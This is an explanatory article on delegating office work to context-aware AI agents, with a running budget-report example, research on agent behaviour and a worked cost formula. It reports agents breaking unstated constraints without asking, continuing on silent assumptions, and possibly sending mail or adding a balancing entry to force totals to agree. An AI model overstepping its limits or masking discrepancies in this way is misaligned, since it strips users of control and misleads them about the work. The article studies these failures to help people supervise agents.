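# Delegating professional work to context-aware AI agents and supervising them

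## What a context-aware agent is and what it means to delegate to one

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools to reach a goal someone has set. A context-aware agent uses its user's files, messages and applications as it works, and it keeps some information from one task for the next. Office workers use such agents to fill in spreadsheets, assemble reports and handle routine mail. The person delegating the work still has to choose the task, describe it, decide what the agent may access or change, and check the results.

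### Assistants and agents

With a chat assistant, the user asks a question or pastes in material, reads the reply, and copies the result to wherever it is needed. An assistant inside one application, which vendors often call a copilot, works on whatever is open there, for example by rewriting a paragraph in a word processor or repairing a formula in a spreadsheet. An agent that works across applications can take a figure from an email, enter it in a spreadsheet, and attach the spreadsheet to a reply without the user copying anything between applications.

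In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, jeremyzyang distinguishes these products by autonomy, which is how long a product can run with little human intervention, and context integration, which is how much of the user's digital surroundings it can read and change. To measure the gap in autonomy, the article uses a sample of 10,000 pairs of almost identical requests that users of Perplexity, an AI search company, had typed into both its search assistant and its agent, Computer. At the median, the agent did roughly 40 times as much machine work per session as the search assistant. Yet only 7.9 percent of the agent's sessions called an outside service through a connector (a link to another application), compared with 1.8 percent for search. At least among these early adopters, much of the extra work seems to have happened inside the agent's own environment.

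The boundaries are also changing. Until September, users of Google's office suite had to prompt the Gemini assistant separately in each application. Now they can ask for work that spans several applications from whichever one they are using, according to Google's *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026). *Less switching, more flow* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of someone browsing a project folder who asks for a cost spreadsheet, which Gemini fills in from the folder and other sources the user has selected.

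OpenAI and Microsoft both tell customers to use chat for quick answers and drafts, and the agent for larger tasks. In *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, the programmer Willison (2026) found OpenAI's version of this advice "almost entirely useless", having used ordinary chat for all the listed tasks for years. Willison listed capabilities that only the agent has, including a full web browser, files that persist between sessions and prompts that run on a schedule. For a supervisor, these capabilities are a better way to distinguish the agent from chat than task size, because the damage an agent can do depends on what it can access and change.

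### How these products reached office workers in 2026

Moor Insights & Strategy's *What I Learned From Six Months Of Using Agentic Assistants For Work* traces context-aware agents to coding tools such as Claude Code, which some developers had begun using for work unrelated to software. According to the article, until early 2026 no agent worked across the email, office suites and local files where most office workers spend their day.

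Anthropic released Claude Cowork on January 12, 2026 (Willison, *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, 2026). The user gives it access to a folder. It makes a plan, then reads, edits and creates files there (Anthropic, *Cowork*, 2026). At first only subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month could use it (Nolan, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, 2026). Within a month Anthropic had opened it to every paid plan and added a Windows version.

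Microsoft followed on March 9 with Copilot Cowork, which Kahn (2026) reported was built on Anthropic's product. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork* describes an agent that turns a request into a plan, draws on the user's mail, meetings and files, and shows proposed changes for approval before applying them. The product became generally available on June 16. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) describes the output as "a completed result, not just a draft or a recommendation". The product stays off until a company's administrators enable it.

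In April, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced agents that a team builds once and then shares. OpenAI also had a coding agent, and by June people outside software made up about a fifth of its users, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). The company then put that agent's technology into a product for general office work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced the product on July 9 and described it as able to act across applications and stay with a project for hours.

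Google announced a personal agent, Gemini Spark, on May 19. Kim (2026), in *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace*, presented it as a shift from answering questions to taking action. In October, Google began a private preview of a broader Gemini agent for large organisations, which also works in Slack and Microsoft's office suite (Sood, 2026, *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work*). Pichai (2026) announced its worldwide expansion on December 9 in *Bringing the Gemini agent to businesses everywhere*. Anthropic had meanwhile opened a waitlist for a more persistent product, an app in which Claude works as a "proactive" agent (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Duet*).

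The companies' own pages are good evidence of what they released and when, but much weaker evidence of how well it works.

### Inside the agent's loop

In an invented example, an analyst spends 240 minutes a month building a 200-row budget report. Some figures arrive by email, others are in a shared spreadsheet, and actual spending is recorded in the accounting system. The analyst combines the three sources, looks into anything odd and sends the report to the department heads. Real uses are similar. OpenAI describes an agent, built by its accounting team, that prepares parts of the month-end close and produces working papers with the inputs and control totals a reviewer needs.

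Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, a survey of research on agents that do digital work, break an assignment like the analyst's into six elements:

- The **task** is the objective plus its constraints, resources, permissions and conditions for completion. Here it might be a 200-row report for October, with nothing sent until the analyst agrees.
- The **model** interprets the information it receives and proposes what to do next.
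- The **harness** is the software around the model. It supplies context, runs the proposed actions, stores memory and handles errors.
- The **workspace** is everything the work touches: the mailbox, the spreadsheet, the accounting system, and the other people who change them.
- The **outcome** is whatever the agent produces, which includes altered records and sent messages as well as documents.
- **Verification** is the check of all this against the task, by a program, a person or another model.

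The agent itself is the model together with its harness, so two products can run the same model and still differ. Microsoft ran 12 prompts through Copilot Cowork and Claude Cowork, both using the same Anthropic model, and calculated that Copilot Cowork cost 30 to 40 percent less per prompt on average. Microsoft was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and the result partly reflects differences in pricing.

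The survey's definition is broad enough to include a question-answering system that reads supplied material and changes nothing, provided someone has delegated the answering to it and the answers are checked. A context-aware agent has a fuller harness than such a system, and its actions change its workspace.

The agent works in a loop. The harness gathers the assignment, any stored notes and an initial view of the workspace, and passes them to the model. The model proposes an action, such as searching the mailbox for this month's budget messages. The harness runs the search and returns the results, which the model uses to propose the next action, such as opening an attachment. The loop continues until a check shows that the report meets the assignment or the agent reaches something it cannot resolve.

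For the budget report, the agent would begin with the mail. It has to find the right messages and, if the head of facilities has sent two different figures, decide which one to use. In the shared spreadsheet, it must find the right tab and establish each number's header, unit and reporting period, because Xu and colleagues point out that a value is not usable evidence until these are known. If the agent has permission to read the accounting system, it exports the month's spending and matches each entry to a row. It then builds the 200 rows, recalculates the totals, compares them with the ledger and goes back to the source of any mismatch.

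Sending the report is the hardest step to correct. Xu and colleagues distinguish an attempted action, an accepted call, a committed effect and a verified effect. If the connection drops after the agent tells the mail program to send, the message may or may not have gone out. The agent should check the sent folder before trying again, because a second attempt may send every department head another copy.

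The survey writes the whole process in two lines:

$$(T, E_0) \xrightarrow{M,H} (\tau_{0:t}, E_t, O_t)$$

$$S_t = V(T, E_0, \tau_{0:t}, E_t, O_t)$$

The model $M$ and harness $H$ start with the task $T$ and the initial workspace $E_0$. By time $t$, they have produced a record of actions and feedback $\tau_{0:t}$, a changed workspace $E_t$ and an outcome $O_t$. The assessment $S_t$ is the result of applying verification $V$ to all of these, including the task and initial workspace. Checking more than the outcome matters in practice because two runs could produce identical reports even though one overwrote a column of the shared spreadsheet, and a reviewer who opened only the report would not find out.

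### When the work ends, and how much the agent must find out

Every assignment uses the same loop, but the conditions vary, and Xu and colleagues describe them with two dimensions. The first, work persistence, is about when responsibility for the work ends. At the low end, the agent is finished once it delivers its result. At the high end, the work stays open because somebody still has to approve it or because later events may disturb it. Persistence is different from how long the agent runs. A job that takes many hours can end when the agent submits its result, while a duty to keep a service within its limits may take a few minutes a week but stay open for a quarter.

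Work openness is how much the agent must discover for itself. When openness is low, the request lists the relevant files, tools and rules. When it is high, the agent has to work out which records matter, where they are, who has changed them and what it may do with them.

Researchers have built tests that combine the two in different proportions. In τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the tools and policies are known from the start, but the agent must get the customer's confirmation before making certain database changes. In Workspace-Bench, by contrast, the agent has to find the relevant files and work out how they depend on each other, but its responsibility ends when it delivers the work. OSWorld 2.0 tasks require more of both. For example, revised budget limits arrive in a team chat, and the agent must reconsider entries in a purchase-order form.

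The analyst's report could fall almost anywhere on this map, depending on the request. If the analyst attaches three files and wants one table back, both dimensions are low. If the request is only "do the October budget report", the agent has to find the sources, so openness is higher. If the analyst also wants the report kept correct until the finance director signs it off, a late correction from one department reopens finished rows, and the agent needs a record of which totals used the old figure. The assignment creates the need for such records, whatever memory design the agent uses to store them.

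### What passes to the agent

Delegation means giving an agent authority to carry out a task on one's behalf. The agent takes over execution, such as searching, copying, calculating and formatting, and has discretion over the choices that the assignment leaves open.

How much discretion the agent gets depends on how broad the request is. An instruction to correct one spreadsheet cell specifies both what to change and the intended result. In what Xu and colleagues call multi-step work, the user specifies only the objective, and the agent may use any sequence of actions that achieves it. A workflow constrains the agent somewhat more, because its stages and approvals are part of the assignment. The broadest requests don't list the files and records involved, so the agent must decide which ones are relevant. The short version of the analyst's request is of this kind. It doesn't specify which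 of the two facilities figures to use, so the analyst left that choice to the agent without meaning to.

Xu and colleagues call the agent "accountable for the result" of delegated work. This is a reasonable statement about what an evaluator should assess, but it fits less well in an office, where a department head who finds a wrong number will write to the analyst who delegated the work.

The analyst is still responsible for supervision, which is everything the delegating person does to direct, watch, correct and check the agent. jeremyzyang describes the change as one from operator to supervisor, and adds that agents reduce the effort each step of the work takes but raise the fixed effort of specifying the job and verifying the result. Some of the analyst's 240 minutes will therefore go to instructions and checks.

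### The principal-agent problem

Economists have long studied a problem that comes with any delegation. A principal hands work to an agent (here meaning any delegate, human or not) who knows things the principal cannot see and may want something different. A homeowner cannot tell whether the builder skimped behind the plaster, and shareholders cannot follow every decision a manager makes. The usual remedies appeal to the delegate's interests through a share of the profits, a bonus, the hope of promotion, or the threat of dismissal.

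Almost the same gap in knowledge exists when people delegate to AI agents. The agent has gone through the mailbox and the ledger, but the analyst sees only 200 rows, which don't show whether the facilities row rests on the first figure or the second. The analyst may also know that facilities always reports in thousands, while the agent lacks this information unless someone has provided it or a file makes it clear.

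The incentives of employment do not carry over to an AI agent. It has no wage or career to lose, so the analyst cannot influence it with a bonus or the threat of dismissal. Nor does it cut corners to get home early. Its failures have other causes, such as a misread instruction, a missing source, or tendencies from its training that diverge from what the user wants, and an employment contract would not correct those. The company that supplies the agent does have a financial incentive. Microsoft prices each Copilot Cowork task by model use, context retrieval, tool calls and running time, so a longer run brings in more revenue, though customers can cap their spending.

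Without incentives, the analyst has to limit what the agent may do and inspect what it did. Inspection is in one respect easier than with a human delegate, because the harness can log every action. Microsoft, for example, says its agent's actions and outputs are auditable. But the log helps only if someone reads it, and reading several hundred steps takes up some of the time the analyst hoped to save.

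## Choosing which tasks to hand over

A task is worth delegating only if briefing the agent, checking its work and dealing with any errors take less time and effort than doing the task unaided. Workers already make this choice every day, though usually for part of a task.

### What workers already hand over

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,106 employed US adults about ten common work tasks. One in five said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such tasks were analysing data (7.1 percent of respondents), reading work documents (5.7 percent) and maintaining records (5.3 percent). The analyst's budget report involves all three.

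Most people who use AI for a task still do much of it themselves. Among those who design software or computer systems, 10 percent leave all or nearly all of that work to AI. The share is below 7 percent for each of the other nine tasks.

Respondents reported saving time on 37 percent of the tasks where AI did part of the work, and on 53 percent of those where it did most or all of it. Handing over more may save more time, but Epoch AI points out that workers may also hand over more when they are trying to save time or when AI is good at the task. Roughly one in six AI-assisted tasks takes longer than before, and this share is similar however much of the task AI does.

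Survey respondents used 66 percent of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. This is weak evidence of quality, because people who don't check an output won't find anything to edit. The survey asked about AI in general, so much of the use probably involved chat assistants.

Anthropic's sample of 1.2 million Cowork sessions covers only agent use. Business operations made up 33.4 percent of the sessions and content creation 16.4 percent. Because these are shares of sessions, heavy users count for more than occasional ones. The figures also come from one company's product and don't measure the quality of the work.

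### What workers want to hand over

What people delegate at work depends partly on what their employers buy and allow. Researchers have therefore also asked people what they would like to delegate. In an early attempt, Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed that four factors explain the choice:

- Motivation: how much the person enjoys the task, wants to master it and values the result.
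- Difficulty: the effort, expertise, creativity and social skill the task requires, and how confident the person is that a human can do it.
- Risk: how likely the task is to fail, how much harm failure would do, and whether someone must answer for it.
- Trust: whether the person believes the AI is able to do the task and will protect their interests, and how much they need it to explain itself.

They collected about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each respondent rated one task on these factors and chose whether to do it without AI, lead with AI's help, let AI lead with human help, or automate it fully. The average response did not favour full automation for any of the 100 tasks.

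Belief in the AI's ability was the best predictor of respondents' willingness to delegate a task. The correlation was 0.52 when they imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking someone else to do it. Risk had no statistically significant correlation with willingness to delegate after correction for the number of tests. For example, respondents rated scheduling an important business meeting as riskier and less enjoyable than reading a bedtime story to their child, and they were more willing to delegate the scheduling.

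Each version of the survey had only about five responses per task, and respondents often disagreed, so the results for individual tasks are unreliable. The AI was also hypothetical. Still, if people choose this way in practice, they give too little weight to how serious an error would be.

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations in early 2025. The workers rated how much they wanted AI to do computer-based tasks from their own jobs, after considering whether they enjoyed the task and feared losing their job. Of the 844 tasks rated, 46.1 percent averaged above the midpoint of the five-point scale. Enthusiasm was mostly mild, with only 7.1 percent of tasks averaging 4 or more.

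The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work, which workers cited in 69 percent of the favourable responses. They cited repetitiveness in almost half. Workers were less keen to give up tasks they enjoyed, and in arts, design and media only 17.1 percent of tasks had a positive average rating for automation.

The researchers also asked 52 AI experts which of these tasks agents could do, and their answers correlated only weakly (0.17) with what workers wanted automated. Tasks that agents can do fall in the "green light" zone if workers want them automated and the "red light" zone if workers want to keep them. Being tired of a task is therefore a good reason to consider delegating it, but little evidence that an agent can do it.

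Shao and colleagues introduced a five-level Human Agency Scale to describe arrangements between full automation and none. The right-hand column below applies the scale to the budget report.

| Level | Human involvement | The budget report |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The agent does the task entirely on its own | The agent builds the report and sends it |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input | The analyst answers one question about the facilities figure |
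| H3 | Agent and human are equal partners and do better than either alone | The agent fills in the rows and the analyst looks into the odd ones |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task | The analyst decides how to treat every disputed figure |
| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement | The analyst directs each step |

H3 was the most common choice among workers in 47 of the 104 occupations. On 47.5 percent of tasks, workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. Shao and colleagues interpret this as a desire for more agency. But workers were rating how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so part of the gap may be a disagreement about what agents can do. The experts were also judging the systems of early 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then. Workers' reasons for keeping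 a task or giving it up are probably less outdated.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI about how much of a task it should do. Each person rated one scenario from each of nine areas, such as travel, personal finance and work, which gave 2,601 ratings of 45 scenarios. On a scale from 0 (AI should do none of the task) to 4 (all of it), travel averaged 2.40, workplace tasks 1.96 and mental health 1.51. Respondents wanted AI to do the entire task in 11.1 percent of workplace ratings, compared with 25.3 percent of communication ratings.

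Trust was again the strongest predictor. With other factors held constant, each additional point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.47 points more desired automation. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. After the same adjustment, desired automation had no measurable link to privacy concerns or to the task's effect on the well-being of people the respondent cared about. Because each person rated trust and automation in the same sitting, the survey can't show that trust makes people more willing to delegate.

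Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some automation how the AI should do the task. They conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and a person keeps control of important decisions. Some answers fit this well. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Respondents asked the AI to carry out the task itself in 48 percent of answers and asked for help or guidance in 66 percent, sometimes both. But they explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision for a person in only 8.8 percent. Many may have taken this control for granted, but the answers are weak evidence that most people would insist on it. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and most respondents knew AI well.

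### How much time an agent saves

To estimate how much time delegation saves, jeremyzyang and co-authors, some of whom work at Perplexity, compared paired requests to the company's search assistant and its agent, Computer. Computer worked on its own for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for search. The researchers estimated that the whole task took 36 minutes with Computer and 269 minutes with search.

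The researchers estimated both totals without timing users. The 36 minutes include 26 minutes of machine time and an assumed 10 minutes for writing the request and reviewing the output. For the 269 minutes, they listed everything Computer did beyond research and assigned each action the time a skilled person might need. They allowed 15 minutes for writing a new file, 10 for editing one, 5 for running a terminal command and half a minute for each click in a web application. They counted research as zero because the search assistant already did it.

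This method assumes that a person would take the same steps as the agent. If the agent edited a spreadsheet six times, the estimate includes an hour of human work, even if a person would have made all the changes in one pass. As a check, the researchers gave a language model only the text of each request and asked how long a professional with the search assistant would need. Its estimates averaged 227 minutes. They also interviewed 25 active users, whose estimates implied that the agent made them from 5 to more than 300 times faster.

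On average, Computer would still save time if the assumed minutes per action were up to 7 times too high, or if oversight took up to 24 times as long as assumed. An agent therefore probably saves time on tasks like these, but the size of the saving is uncertain. The users were early adopters, and some may have sent the same request to both products because the first answer disappointed them.

For a supervisor, the estimate's larger gap is that it omits the time spent repairing errors and the losses from errors that nobody catches. The researchers judged quality by what users did next, which misses errors that users didn't notice, such as a wrong total. Clear signs of dissatisfaction followed 1.3 percent of requests to Computer and 2.9 percent of requests to search.

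### A break-even test

jeremyzyang and co-authors also set out a simple model of when an agent is worth using. A task with $s$ steps costs

$$C(s) = f + ms$$

where $f$ is the fixed cost of specifying the task and reviewing the result, and $m$ is the cost of each step. Because an agent raises $f$ and lowers $m$, it is cheaper than a chat assistant only when the task has more steps than

$$s^{*} = \frac{f_{\text{agent}} - f_{\text{chat}}}{m_{\text{chat}} - m_{\text{agent}}}$$

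Suppose briefing and reviewing take 20 minutes with an agent and 2 with a chat assistant, and each step takes the user 1 minute with the agent and 4 with chat. The agent needs 18 more minutes of briefing and review but saves 3 minutes per step, so it is quicker only for tasks of more than 6 steps. Looking up one department's budget is quicker in chat, while a 200-row report takes far more than 6 steps and is quicker with the agent.

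In this model every finished task has its full value, so it leaves out errors. A fuller test compares the time the person would need to do the task, $T$, with the expected cost of delegating it. Delegation is worthwhile if

$$T > b + r + pcw + p(1-c)L$$

Here $b$ is the time to brief the agent and $r$ is the time to review its work. $p$ is the chance that the work contains an error, and $c$ is the chance that the review catches it. Repairing a caught error takes time $w$, and a missed error causes a loss $L$, also expressed in minutes.

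This example uses invented inputs for the analyst's budget report. $T$ is 240 minutes, briefing takes 20 minutes, and review takes 40. One report in five contains an error, the review catches three-quarters of those errors, and a repair takes 60 minutes. The loss from a missed error might be 600 minutes if it leads to a corrected report and some apologetic emails, or 6,000 if it leads a department to commit money it doesn't have. The table gives the results in minutes.

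| Loss if missed | Review time | Errors caught | Briefing and review | Expected repairs | Expected loss from missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 40 | 75% | 60 | 9 | 30 | 99 |
| 6,000 | 40 | 75% | 60 | 9 | 300 | 369 |
| 6,000 | 80 | 95% | 100 | 11 | 60 | 171 |
| 600 | 80 | 95% | 100 | 11 | 6 | 117 |

With the smaller loss, the total for delegation is 99 minutes, which makes it clearly worthwhile. With the larger loss, the total is 369 minutes, and the analyst should do the report unaided unless the review improves. If doubling the review time raises the share of errors caught to 95 percent, the total falls to about 171 minutes and delegation is worthwhile again. The longer review isn't worthwhile with the smaller loss, because it raises the total from 99 minutes to 117.

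With the original 40-minute review, delegation breaks even when a missed error causes a loss of 3,420 minutes, or 57 hours, of work. If the loss is 6,000 minutes, delegation is worthwhile only if the agent makes errors in fewer than about 12 percent of reports. The analyst will rarely know these quantities precisely, but a rough guess is often enough to show whether a task is worth delegating.

The test also applies to parts of a task. Collecting and matching the figures takes most of the 240 minutes, and the analyst can check the result against the ledger. Sending the finished report takes perhaps two minutes, so delegating it saves almost no time, and an email to the wrong people is hard to take back. The analyst might reasonably delegate the collecting and matching but send the report themselves.

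The formula uses averages, which suit a monthly report but are less suitable where a single error could end a career or a company. It also omits what the agent charges and, more importantly, the analyst's own errors. Suppose one in fifty of the analyst's own reports goes out with an error that takes 6,000 minutes to deal with. This adds an expected 120 minutes to the 240, for a total of 360, almost the same as the 369 minutes for delegating with the shorter review. The decision can therefore depend on how often the analyst makes mistakes.

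### Why people delegate the wrong cases

People are often poor judges of their own mistakes. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) examines how this affects delegation, using an image classifier that predates today's agents.

Participants classified 100 photographs, choosing from ten labels for each, and earned five cents for every correct answer. One group worked alone. A second group knew the AI's overall accuracy and could pass it any photograph, earning the same five cents if the AI was right. In a third group, the AI classified the photographs and passed one to a person whenever its confidence score was below the average accuracy of people working alone.

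| Arrangement | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |

People and the AI tended to misclassify different photographs, so dividing the work well could be more accurate than using either alone. If every photograph that only one of them could classify had gone to that one, accuracy would have been about 90 percent. The AI's simple rule for delegating achieved most of that possible gain. When people delegated, they were less accurate than if they had handed everything to the AI, and their small advantage over people working alone was not statistically significant.

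Among photographs that at least 70 percent of people could classify, people handed the harder ones to the AI more often. Below that threshold, they handed over roughly 18 percent of photographs, whether these were moderately hard or nearly impossible. *Enhancing AI Use*, a later paper on the same problem, reports that earlier research commonly found people delegating too seldom and delegating the wrong tasks.

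Two possible explanations are that participants disliked relying on an algorithm and that they didn't know a good rule for delegating. Fügener and colleagues tested both with 453 new participants, who rated how certain they were about each photograph. The researchers advised one group to delegate whenever they were less than fully certain. For another group, they automatically delegated every photograph that a participant was less than fully certain about. Participants who received the advice mostly followed it, which is evidence against the first explanation. Yet accuracy rose by only 1.9 percentage points with advice, which was not statistically significant, and by 2.7 points with automatic delegation.

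Participants had some metaknowledge, meaning knowledge of what they do and don't know, although the researchers conclude that they lacked it. In the group without a rule, people who kept a photograph were right 87 percent of the time when they felt fully certain and 43 percent of the time when they felt least certain. But they were still wrong on about one in eight of the photographs they felt sure of, and a rule that depends on certainty cannot prevent those errors.

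An analyst knows the budget report much better than these participants knew dog breeds, but that knowledge may help less than expected when analysts judge their own ability. Fügener and colleagues cite earlier research in which training barely improved such judgements. A list of the corrections department heads requested over the past year would probably be a better guide to the analyst's error rate than the analyst's own impression.

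The experiment also suggests that the analyst could delegate all 200 rows and ask the agent to return any it is unsure about, such as the row with two facilities figures. Handing back uncertain cases worked in the experiment because the classifier's confidence was accurate on average. Its scores implied that it would get about 77 of the 100 photographs right, and it did. An office agent that is confident about a wrong figure would not return that row, so the analyst would still need to check some of the rows the agent kept.

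## Writing the assignment

An agent flags the rows it is unsure about only if someone tells it to, so the quality of the work depends partly on what the analyst thinks to write down. The most important parts of an assignment are the goal, the sources to rely on, the constraints, how to tell when the work is done, and when the agent must stop and ask.

### Why instructions leave gaps

People can't list in advance everything that might matter to them, and they often leave out whatever seems obvious, according to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026). An analyst who has known for years that facilities reports its figures in thousands is unlikely to mention it. Wording that seems precise can also be ambiguous. "October spending" could mean invoices dated in October, invoices that arrived in October, or payments made in October. Some gaps in an assignment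 appear only once the work starts. For example, nobody knows that facilities has sent two different figures until somebody opens both emails.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what people leave out of their questions to a research agent. In two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent, they identified 203 cases in which a researcher rewrote a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of them, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. The added information included a limit on scope, such as a period or place, in 45 percent of these 176 cases, a precise technical term in 37 percent, and a preference about the answer in 33 percent.

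The team then removed such details from published test questions and gave both versions to three research agents. Answers to the vaguer questions met fewer of the needs expressed in the complete ones, and missing scope or terminology hurt the answers more than missing preferences. The citations were about as accurate for both versions. Most often the agents showed no sign of noticing the gaps, and when they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued. A user could therefore read a long, well-sourced report before discovering that it answers a different question.

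An assignment doesn't have to include every detail. *LHAW* (2026) points out that an agent can sometimes infer a missing detail from its surroundings, for example by listing the contents of a folder, and that a question is worth asking only if the answer is worth the interruption. The analyst can leave out the column headings if last month's report is in the folder, but the agent can't learn from the folder which of two conflicting figures the analyst would accept.

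### Which gaps do the most harm

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured the effect of each kind of gap. They wrote complete requests for 48 tasks, such as a sales report built from a policy and a table of transactions. They then made the goal, the context (such as which source to use) or the constraints ambiguous, or left them out. They ran five models, each in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs, and judged every run against the complete request. The table shows the results when information was left out.

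| Missing from the request | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Asked the user something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | — |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

When a request lacked a goal, agents usually failed to finish, which a supervisor would notice. When it lacked constraints, they finished as often as with a complete request, but they broke the unstated rules and almost never asked for clarification. Agents also processed about 62 percent more text when context was missing than when requests were complete, possibly because they had to find and compare candidate sources.

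Two features of the experiment exaggerate these effects. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so a run that sensibly paused to ask usually counted as unfinished. Some of the requests without constraints also encouraged what the omitted rule prohibited. In a meeting-scheduling task, for example, the request encouraged the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful, although the complete version prohibited using that material. Simply omitting the rule would probably cause fewer violations. But even when a request kept an ambiguous version of the constraints, agents obeyed them in only 46.6 percent of runs and asked questions in 5.8 percent.

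Huang and colleagues advise users who are short of time to state the constraints first, then the required result, then the inputs. They didn't test this advice, but it follows from the table, because constraints are the part an agent is least likely to ask about.

### A weak and a strong assignment

The analyst's short request was "do the October budget report". A stronger version might read:

> Build the October budget report as a new spreadsheet in the Reports folder, with the same 200 rows and the same columns as September's. Department heads will use it to decide how much they can still spend this year. Take each budget from the department head's email if there is one, and otherwise from the shared spreadsheet. Take spending from the accounting system, counting only invoices dated in October. Facilities reports its figures in thousands. Don't change the shared spreadsheet or the accounting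 records, don't send anything to anyone, and never alter a figure to make the totals agree. The report is finished when every figure has its source beside it and total spending matches the October ledger. If a department has sent two different budgets, leave its budget cell blank, list both at the top of the report and carry on with the other rows. If you can't open a source, or the totals still differ after you recheck the rows, stop and tell me.

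The two requests allow different behaviour at several points in the work:

| What the agent meets | Under the short request, it could | Under the longer one, it should |
|---|---|---|
| Two budgets from facilities | Use whichever email it opens first | List both and leave the cell blank |
| An October invoice that the company paid in November | Count it in either month | Count it in October |
| A facilities budget of 410 | Enter 410 | Enter 410,000 |
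| Totals that differ by 900 | Deliver the report anyway, or add a balancing entry | Recheck the rows, then stop and report the difference |
| A finished report | Email it to the department heads | Save it and wait |

A good agent might handle some of these correctly given only the short request. It could compare facilities' budget with September's to work out the unit. But more context can also mislead it. The sent folder shows the analyst emailing this report to the department heads every month, so the agent may assume that sending it is part of the job.

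The longer request still doesn't cover every case, such as a department that closed in October or a credit note that arrives late. If the analyst wants the report kept correct until the finance director signs it off, Xu and colleagues would add the conditions to maintain, the period they cover, and what ends or renews the duty. The request also takes longer to write, but most of the extra time is spent in the first month. In November the analyst can reuse nearly all of it and add whatever turned out to be missing in October.

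### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Most of the longer request is what the analyst knows about budgets. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some evidence on how much such knowledge helps. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Models read the transcripts, and the researchers saw only aggregate results.

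A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. They made about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average.

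The model also rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse. The rating is separate from coding ability. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can specify the reconciliation rules a script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong at month-end.

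A novice's prompt typically led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Part of the difference comes from the type of work. After Anthropic adjusted for the type of work, the task's estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9 percent more actions. That compounds to about 41 percent more actions for experts than for novices, far less than the unadjusted gap.

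To measure success, a model judged from the transcript whether the user had achieved what they set out to do. Anthropic called a success verified if the transcript also contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved code changes that matched the work. It compared sessions of similar kind, value, date, subject and user background:

- Novice sessions reached verified success 15 percent of the time, and sessions rated intermediate or higher 28 to 33 percent.
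- At least partial success was much more common, at 77 percent for novices and 91 to 92 percent from intermediate level up.
- Among sessions that ran into trouble, verified success rose from 4 percent for novices to 15 percent for experts. Novices abandoned 19 percent of such sessions, and everyone else 5 to 7 percent.

Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to get most of the benefit. Coding background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else.

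These figures don't show that expertise causes success. Both ratings came from the same transcript, and they overlap. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert and also produces the evidence used to verify success. When a session goes badly, the user may look less expert because the conversation is confused. People also choose their own tasks, and Anthropic's adjustments can only partly correct for that. Among troubled sessions, for example, the experts' tasks were worth about twice as much as the novices', so the two groups were probably stuck on different kinds of problem.

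Coding is also unusually easy to verify. Programmers have automated tests, whereas the only comparable check on the budget report is the ledger total. Only 13 percent of the sessions produced analysis or prose, though that share was growing. The study also excluded automated runs, and its data couldn't show whether anyone used the results. Subject knowledge probably helps with office work too, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

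### Goal, plan or steps

The analyst can state only a goal, agree a plan with the agent before it starts, or prescribe the steps.

| Approach | What the analyst does | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | Describes the result and its limits | The agent makes more choices, so there is more to review, and a misreading may surface only at the end |
| Plan first | States the goal, then reads and corrects the agent's plan | The work waits for approval, and the plan can't anticipate everything in the files |
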